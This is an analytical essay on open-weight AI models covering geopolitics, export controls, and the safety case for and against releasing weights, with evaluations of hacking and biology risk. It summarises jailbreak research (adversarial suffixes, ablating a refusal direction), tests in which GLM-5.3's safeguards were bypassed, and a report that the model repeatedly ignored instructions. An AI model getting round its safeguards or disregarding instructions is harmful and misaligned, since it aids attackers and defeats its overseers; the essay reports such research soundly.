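According to a16z, the country whose models become the "default layer" for AI development gains long-run influence over the technology. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, describes how a country's models could become the default. Wide adoption leads outsiders to improve the models, and better models attract more users.

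Meta's experience is a reason to doubt that a lead in open models lasts. In January 2025 Llama had 37.4% of the OpenRouter traffic that Lambert and Brand measured. By August, after the disappointing Llama 4, it had dropped out of the top ten open models. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released a model in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the traffic in January 2026. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivative models, so people who had adapted it were slower to leave than people who used it through OpenRouter. But if the default model can change within a year, being the default brings less lasting power than a16z fears, and the United States could regain the position as quickly as it lost it.

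### What a supplier gains

Advocates usually mention technical standards first. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that those who pioneer the standards of each technological revolution win in the long term. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

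So far the technical standards have mostly stayed American. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open models, designed its interface to work with software written for OpenAI's, so it follows a standard set by a closed American company. Most developers also use PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA, whichever country their model comes from.

Chips could matter more. When a lab publishes weights, makers of Chinese chips can tune their hardware and software to the model, and foreign buyers might later want those chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that domestic products were rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage. But he also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's and that production is limited, so China has few to export. And a Chinese lab could share its weights with Huawei without publishing them.

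The second gain is customers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) suggests that developers who use Qwen may go on to rent computers from Alibaba. But they can also run Qwen on computers rented from Amazon. Li Zixuan of Z.ai told an interviewer that his company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". In other words, American customers will use a Chinese model but don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. Much of the revenue from running the model then goes to American hosts, while the company that made it gains publicity, some talent and perhaps a licence fee.

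Lawfare compares open weights with the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to poorer countries twenty years ago. Ethiopia became so dependent on one Chinese supplier that it took years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain any bargaining power. The comparison works for data centres, chips and maintenance contracts, which a Chinese company can sell along with a free model, but less well for the weights. Replacing a country's phone masts takes years, while a host can load a different model in an afternoon. A company that has fine-tuned the old model and tested its products with it will need longer.

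A third gain is influence over what people read. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, warns that Chinese models carry the Communist Party's information controls wherever people adopt the models. CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. According to Just Security (2026), the reports found the models deeply aligned with the Party's ideology.

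Users who have a model's weights can change how it answers. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on about 300 subjects that Beijing censors. The work cost far less than making R1. Perplexity knew what to look for, but a slant in how a model describes Chinese companies or land disputes would be harder to notice, and nobody can look up where it came from while the training data is secret. Most users will never check. A government that supplies an open model can therefore have a good deal of influence over careless users, though very little over determined ones.

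a16z hopes that American leadership in open source will put "American values at the center of our AI future". But if users can easily remove Beijing's preferences from Qwen, they can also remove Washington's from an American model such as gpt-oss. A foreign government could fine-tune an American model to follow that government's own censorship rules.

When others modify an open model, the benefit its developer is most likely to keep is access to their improvements. If a researcher in Brazil publishes a way to make Qwen run faster, Alibaba can use it, and so can Alibaba's rivals. A country therefore gains something by supplying the models that others build on, but it gets much less control than it would from owning a telephone network or a closed model.

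### The withdrawal of Claude in June 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) notes that the government was worried about the models' hacking abilities. The government lifted the controls after about three weeks. According to Lawfare, these were the first US export controls applied to an AI model instead of to chips.

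Within days of the withdrawal, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run, regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen. Sakana, a leading Japanese lab, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" from its new Fugu Ultra. Lawfare sees all three announcements as responses to American policy. The advertising plainly was a response, but training a strong model takes more than a few days, so these developers must have begun before the withdrawal.

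Governments reacted more cautiously. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that the European Union stressed digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology it relies on. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wants "strategic autonomy" but also wants to work with trusted partners. He added that the United States needs its technology to be used around the world to keep its position.

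None of this shows that foreign users abandoned American models, but they had learned that they needed a fallback no government could switch off. An American open-weight model would serve that purpose as well as a Chinese one, because the US government could not take back copies that users had already downloaded.

The episode also complicates the administration's plan to sell American AI abroad. In April the Commerce Department opened the American AI Exports Program, which lets companies seek federal support for selling full packages of chips, models and software to foreign partners. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that the program's success may depend on meeting buyers' demands for sovereignty. The department's own actions two months later gave buyers a reason to make those demands.

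### Washington's support for open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-source and open-weight AI. It says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research. The plan leaves the decision to publish to each developer. It calls for the government to make computing power easier for startups and academics to buy, widen researchers' access to private companies' computers, models and data, and help smaller businesses adopt open models.

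The month after the plan appeared, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2 for open models for science. That would pay for many models the size of Olmo 3, but it is modest compared with the cost of a frontier model. The largest technology companies spend that much on AI in a few hours or days.

American companies have released more open models since. On 1 December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. Judging by gpt-oss, an American open model can find users without being the best in the world, as long as it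 is among the best of its size.

### The debate on banning Chinese models

Some people in Washington would rather restrict the competition. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI. Cheung and Wang write that by July 2026 the discussion had turned to banning open-weight models based on their country of origin and requiring labels that disclose it. The article in Just Security lists weak safeguards, smuggled chips, distillation and use by the Chinese military as the main reasons for restrictions. It adds the economic argument that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers in their home market.

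A ban on Chinese models would be easiest to apply to federal agencies, which could stop buying products that contain them. The government could also forbid American cloud companies to host the models. This would affect most business users, because few companies run large models on their own machines. Stopping people from downloading the files would be much harder. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban at all.

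Seventy percent of new derivative models start from Chinese ones, so officials would also have to decide whether an American company's product still counts as Chinese after retraining, and how to identify the original model if the company doesn't disclose it.

US law also gives the government little control over open models. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The government could take Claude Fable 5 off the market because Anthropic still controlled the model, but it had no similar way to withdraw GLM-5.2.

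A ban would give American open models a protected market at home, but it would take cheap models away from American startups and researchers. It would not persuade a company in São Paulo or Singapore to switch to American models. Another article in Just Security argues more broadly that restrictions may delay rivals but cannot determine who leads when developers on every continent share and adapt models. Someone who wants the United States to supply the world's models therefore has more reason to support American open releases than a ban. The case for restrictions is stronger in defence, power grids and other sensitive uses, where a hidden flaw could do serious harm and buyers can afford an alternative.

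### Openness with control in China

China's government supports open models even though it censors the internet and nobody can recall a model once it is released. Cheung and Wang explain the policy mainly by China's shortage of chips. Liang puts China's computing power at 5% of America's. When Chinese labs publish weights, developers around the world help improve the models, and foreign hosts supply the machines that serve foreign users. Ministries, banks and the army can also run an open model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

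China also has a diplomatic motive. In July 2026, 29 countries joined a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which Beijing promises to help poorer countries use AI. But Chinese companies do not all follow the same strategy. Stanford HAI recounts that Baidu moved from closed models to publishing some of its best. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

Webster does not read Xi Jinping's call that month to "encourage open source and openness" as a promise that releases would continue, though many observers did. Xi's next point in the speech was about security and control, and the phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, before today's language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. He doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing close its models, because anyone who tried to organise protests with one would still have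 to use China's heavily monitored internet. He thinks Beijing is more likely to close them over a model that could be used to attack Chinese computer systems.

Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), Jamison treats the reports as a sign that China was choosing to guard its technology, and as a reason for the United States to spread its own as widely as possible.

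On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They are milder than Jamison expected. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said most AI would remain free to export. The draft exempts technology that is already public, as well as access through apps and programming interfaces. Open-source exports that need a licence get a simpler procedure.

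Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, gave more detail a week later. The rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classifies as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data". The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than two trillion weights, or abilities among the top ten in the world. The account added that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company had confirmed this when Stan wrote.

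The draft's thresholds would exempt most of the models people download. The small Qwen models are hundreds of times smaller than the size limit. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is above it, and any Chinese model good enough to worry American labs would probably be among the world's top ten. Chinese developers would therefore need official permission to publish the kind of models that brought China close to the frontier in open AI, which is what American supporters of open release most want to avoid at home.

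CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. A columnist in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) judges that Beijing is still allowing open releases but making clear that it can stop them. The two reported approvals support that reading, since they came within a week, which suggests that officials want releases to continue for now, though they could also refuse approval.

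Foreign companies that build on the largest Chinese models now face a risk similar to the one Claude's customers faced in June, though it would affect them more slowly. Their copies of K3 would keep working, but Beijing could deny them access to K3's successor.

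## The safety objection that released weights cannot be recalled

A company in São Paulo may value a model that no government can switch off, but a criminal gets the same protection. If a developer discovers a month after release that its model is very good at breaking into hospital networks, the developer can't take back the copies or find out who has them. How much this matters depends on what the model can do, and on whether attackers could already do it by other means.

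### What a developer gives up on release

Most of the usual safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. Trained refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge are part of the weights, so they remain after release, but users can weaken them through further training.

| Safeguard | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer looks for signs of misuse in its traffic | The developer can't see copies on other people's machines |
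| Filters | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Account bans | The developer cuts off abusers | Nobody needs an account |
| Updates | Every user gets the repaired version | Users can keep the old one |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Further training can remove the refusals |
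| Filtered training data | The model never learned certain dangerous material | Users can teach it the material, with more effort |

Closed models' safeguards fail too. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out that customers who are allowed to fine-tune a closed model can sometimes weaken its refusals. But the model's developer can fix the weakness for everyone, while an open developer can only release a better version and hope people use it.

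It is also hard to release weights to only some people. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later.

Some control remains when people rent an open model from a hosting company. As Kapoor and colleagues note, these hosts know which models they are running, so developers could arrange some monitoring with them. This could cover many users of a very large model such as Kimi K3, but someone planning a crime can avoid the hosts that monitor. Some very capable models are also much smaller, which makes them easier to run without a host. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as K3, and at one byte per weight it could fit on a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips.

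The security researcher Joshua Saxe wants American labs to publish more weights, but he argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams monitor and block them there. He adds that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training. If he is right, the safeguards lost when weights are released do stop some people.

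Because release is permanent, a developer may have reason to wait even if its model is probably safe. It can still publish later, but it can never unpublish. Suppose open release is worth b a month, there is a probability p that it causes net damage H, and further testing has a chance d of revealing the danger. Waiting is then worthwhile for up to m months:

$m = p \times d \times H / b$

To take invented figures, if delaying a release costs $100 million a month, the model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and waiting gives a 50% chance of discovering the danger, the developer should be willing to wait up to two and a half months. But if a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, much of the damage will happen anyway, and waiting achieves less.

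### Marginal risk

The comparison with what would happen anyway is the idea behind marginal risk, the risk that open release adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds very little if an encyclopedia explains it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues, who included employees of Meta and Hugging Face as well as academics, set out six steps for assessing it. They applied these to software that finds security flaws automatically:

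1. Identify the threat. A lone hacker, a criminal group or a state uses a model to find flaws in other people's software.
2. Describe the existing risk. Attackers have long had automatic tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers, search their own software first and pay outsiders who report flaws.
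4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In February 2024 the team knew of no case in which attackers had successfully automated this work with an open model. A closed developer would also struggle to spot such misuse, because honest engineers look for flaws too.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Language models had already improved a popular tool that defenders use to test software.
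6. State the uncertainties. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and no good defence was available. So the framework can also support the case against open release.

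They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though this did not mean they were wrong.

The framework alone cannot determine whether a developer should publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Assessors using it can also approve a series of releases that together do a lot of harm. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, its marginal risk is low, however dangerous the models eventually become. Assessors can avoid this by comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date as well as with the latest release.

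### The US government's advice in 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported its findings on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence of risks, evaluate it and act if necessary, possibly by restricting access.

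Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, the government should consider intervening once "the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which quotes this passage, calls it a relatively high standard. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reported that NTIA also admitted measuring either the risks or the benefits was "extremely difficult".

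The advice to monitor still makes sense. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model came out. The advice against restrictions was always narrower than people who cite it may suggest, because NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) limits it to "currently available systems". The full report offers little insight into later ones.

The models of 2026 are much more capable than Llama 3.1. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so this doesn't prove that the attacker used open weights. NTIA's conclusion about 2024 therefore can't settle what to do about the newer models, but its test can still be used to decide.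 The agency also wanted the government to keep the ability to intervene, and Cheung and Wang found that the government lacks that ability once weights are published.

### How far open models trail in hacking

If open models stay behind closed ones, defenders with access to the best closed models have some time to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones.

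The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, and eight needed the skills of someone with more than ten years in security. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was about five months behind.

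In the second part, the models attacked simulated networks on their own. One network simulated a company with about 20 machines, and a complete attack took 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even then.

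AISI concludes that open models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. Open models are also much cheaper to use.

| Cost | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per short task that both models in a pair always solved | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |
| Per network attack of 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | $85 | $1.19 |

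Tasks cost 40% as much to run on GLM-5.2 as on Opus 4.6, and about 2% as much on V4-Pro as on Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other hosts, so the real costs may differ. Low prices matter most to attackers who want to try thousands of targets, and less to criminals who avoid paying by using stolen accounts.

The simulated networks had no staff fighting back and no alarms that penalised a clumsy attacker, so the results are a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended bank. AISI also used fewer network simulations than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. But the testers did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, which probably made them look slightly less capable than they are.

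By the standards of Kapoor and colleagues, the study does part of one step well. It measures what the models can do, and its assumptions are clear. It does not cover who the attackers would be, how much damage they already do with other tools or how well ordinary defences would stop them. It also does not measure how often closed models' safeguards defeat an attacker. That number is essential because an open model that only matches an older closed one adds no new ability to the world, but makes an existing one available to people whom the closed developer would have stopped. If closed models' safeguards stopped nobody, the marginal risk of publishing GLM-5.2 would come mainly from its lower price.

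Criminals were slow to exploit what models could do. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 let them build their own hacking assistants instead of buying them from other criminals. But many of the AI-written attack programs researchers had seen by June were not very good, and few attackers yet had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

The measurements were soon out of date. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks. That was about 1.5 times GLM-5.2's score but still far below Claude Mythos Preview's.

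### The evidence on biological risk

A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could do far more harm than one that helped a hacker, but the evidence for this risk is thinner. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, one by the research institute RAND and one by OpenAI. Neither found that language models gave people significantly better access to the information needed for an attack than the internet alone. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

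Later models did better in planning exercises. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a small trial in which people planned how to obtain such a weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and released it with stricter protections.

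Someone with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either AI help or only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

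The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026. None of these studies compared an open model with a closed one, so they do not measure marginal risk. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking results.

The strongest reason to treat biology separately is that defences take so long. Amodei argues in Anthropic's July statement that a capable enough model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines. A software company can write and distribute a fix within a gap of four to seven months, but no country could develop, test and give everyone a new vaccine in that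 time, so a delay that makes open release tolerable for hacking could be far too short for biology.

### Attempts to make open release safer

A developer can first test how dangerous its model would be in the wrong hands. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at hazardous biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that even this version did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. The altered gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open models, but it did not substantially advance them.

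Testing the altered model is the right approach, because anyone can alter an open model and remove its safeguards. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and people keep finding better ways to fine-tune. A closed developer can repeat the test every year and withdraw a model that fails, but OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss, so its judgment before release had to be right.

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the model's refusals exposes little. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering material related to biological threats from the text used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. That was over ten times better than methods applied after training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

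The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for. It would probably help less with hacking, because finding a flaw in a program takes similar skills to fixing it. Removing those skills would make a model a much worse programming assistant.

In modular training, the developer tries to confine what the model learns about a dangerous subject to a separate group of weights. It can then delete those weights from the public version and keep the complete model for vetted customers. Amodei calls recent work on this by Anthropic and AE Studio promising. In an earlier experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues used a related method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge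 took seven times as many training steps as it did when a standard method had been used to remove it from a finished model. Developers still need to show that this works on models thousands of times larger.

Other researchers are trying to build models whose safeguards resist tampering. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that a recent study had found no approach that withstands every attack. Filtering and modular training may therefore make misuse more expensive without making any powerful model safe to publish. That could stop amateurs, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford the extra training.

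### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai made the best-known attempt at a cautious release of a very capable open model. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments. *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here* (Knight, 2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model almost as good at hacking and coding tasks as the best publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

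Because of these abilities, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use the model. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

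Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Only one of the three protections, the trained refusals, is part of the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people changed or used the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

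The value of a staged release depends largely on how long a head start it gives defenders. Anthropic's partners had about two months with Mythos Preview before the public got a comparable model. Z.ai's partners had two weeks. A security team might find many flaws in that time, but it could hardly expect every hospital and small business to install the fixes.

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

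Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a test limited to simple techniques does not show how well Claude would resist a determined expert. Still, others have confirmed much of what Anthropic found. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 long, multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other openly available model the firm had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AISI had found that the safeguards on the earlier GLM-5.2 barely hindered its testers.

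In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. A closed developer could also send out a fix for a model that does something harmful unprompted, while an open developer could not.

The main dispute is about what happens after weights are released. Nathan Lambert, who tracks the adoption of open models, argued in early autumn that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. He thought that people who warned of disaster had made a falsifiable prediction and were on course to be wrong.

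In late October so many serious security flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, and Lambert stresses that finding a flaw is only one step in a crime.

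A wave of disclosures also doesn't show by itself that open weights have made the world more dangerous, because people who fix software disclose flaws too. To judge that, we would need to know how many attacks used GLM-5.3, how many of those attackers a closed model would have blocked, and whether the model helped defenders more than attackers. By NTIA's standard, the case for restricting open weights to prevent hacking is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024 but still unproven. GLM-5.3's early record is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but not against a slower rise in successful attacks.

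Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that holding back American developers is unlikely to keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. That is a good objection to an American rule that only delays American models. It is weaker against an international rule, or against holding back a developer that is clearly ahead of every other publisher of open weights.

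### Mandatory testing and the fear of a ban

Amodei proposes to settle such disputes model by model. He regards open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good, and says that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not address his safety worries, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead wants mandatory tests of capable models before release, covering cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). He wants the tests to establish whether openness makes a model more dangerous, and whether its developer can do anything about that.

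He considers the idea close to a consensus because the Trump administration and some companies had moved toward it. But many supporters of open models want rules to respond to demonstrated harm, and testing before release is meant to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. Their strongest objection is that a test could apply the same rules to everyone and still block only open models.

Suppose two companies submit equally capable models, and examiners find that either could help an inexperienced person attack a power company. The closed developer passes after adding filters and monitoring its users, but the open developer fails because its safeguards would not survive release. Amodei concedes in his statement that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights. Above a certain level of ability, then, his test might amount to the ban he says he does not want.

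This doesn't make the test unfair if the danger is real and only the closed developer can reduce it. A rule requiring working brakes isn't biased against a driver whose car has none. But the test's effect depends almost entirely on the level of danger at which a model fails. If examiners had set that limit at the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026, they could have blocked GLM-5.2 in June and every stronger open model since. As models improved, a fixed limit would also block cheap, ordinary ones, even if defenders had already learned to cope with them.

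Examiners could reduce this problem by offering more outcomes than pass and fail. They could delay publication by six months so that defenders could first use the model to repair important software, or require the developer to remove particular knowledge from the model before publishing it. *Media Monitor* notes that many experts favour a staged approach, in which a model starts closed and becomes more accessible as people gain confidence in its safety. Regular reviews of the limit would also help. For biology, examiners might have to refuse outright, because a few months' delay would not give anyone time to prepare.

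Amodei says the tests also need to be global to be effective, and he thinks Beijing might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten China too. Under Beijing's draft export rules, Chinese officials would decide which of the country's strongest models may go abroad, but they have not agreed to base those decisions on American or international safety tests.

Until they do, American examiners would face an awkward choice about any open model that was no better at hacking than GLM-5.3. Refusing it would prevent little harm, since attackers can already download GLM-5.3 from China. But approving it for that reason would let the least cautious developer in the world set their standard.

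## Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

A hospital can download GLM-5.3 as easily as a criminal who wants to break into its network can. Nvidia and the other signatories of the July letter think the hospital gains more, because outsiders can test and study a published model, security teams can run it themselves, and one company's mistake does less damage when many companies supply models. They base much of this argument on open-source software, which they say proved that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

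### Fixing code and fixing weights

Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. OpenSSL, a free program that much of the web relied on, contained the Heartbleed flaw for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. The flaw let attackers steal passwords and keys from web servers. AI now reviews some of the code that volunteers had not checked. The flaws that Z.ai's models found in open-source projects had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average, according to news.baeke.info (2026), and the oldest dated from 1981.

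Once somebody finds a flaw in code, a programmer can usually correct it, and other people can check the correction. But old copies can still contain the flaw. The researcher Roi Nisimi looks for security fixes that a project has made in its main code but not in the versions it has released. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, notes that such searches used to be very hard and are now very easy. An attacker who does the same search gets a list of known flaws that can still be exploited.

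Unlike ordinary software, a model has no faulty line of code to correct. If testers get it to explain how to make a poison, its developer can train it to refuse, but can't be sure that the training covers every way of asking. Users also have different reasons to update. A company installs a software patch because the flaw endangers it, while someone who uses a model to attack other people wants to keep the version without the new safeguards. The comparison with software therefore works fairly well for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as a tendency to produce insecure code, but badly for safeguards against misuse.

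### What researchers learned from open weights

Outsiders using a closed chatbot can see little more than its answers. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer, and watch or edit the model's internal activity.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to search for strings of apparently meaningless text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's closed chatbots too, though rarely on Claude. So closed labs learned about a weakness in their own products from research on open models.

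A year later, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The result is strong evidence that trained refusals are shallow, but the method also gave everyone an easy way to remove them.

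Employees of a closed lab could have run both experiments on their own models, so only outsiders needed open weights. Outsiders are useful because a lab may not want to publish embarrassing results. Neither team needed a frontier model, so their work supports publishing small or older models more than publishing the newest. But some behaviour appears only in very capable systems, and in the summer of 2026 outside researchers needed OpenAI's cooperation to study an alarming example.

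### The attack on Hugging Face

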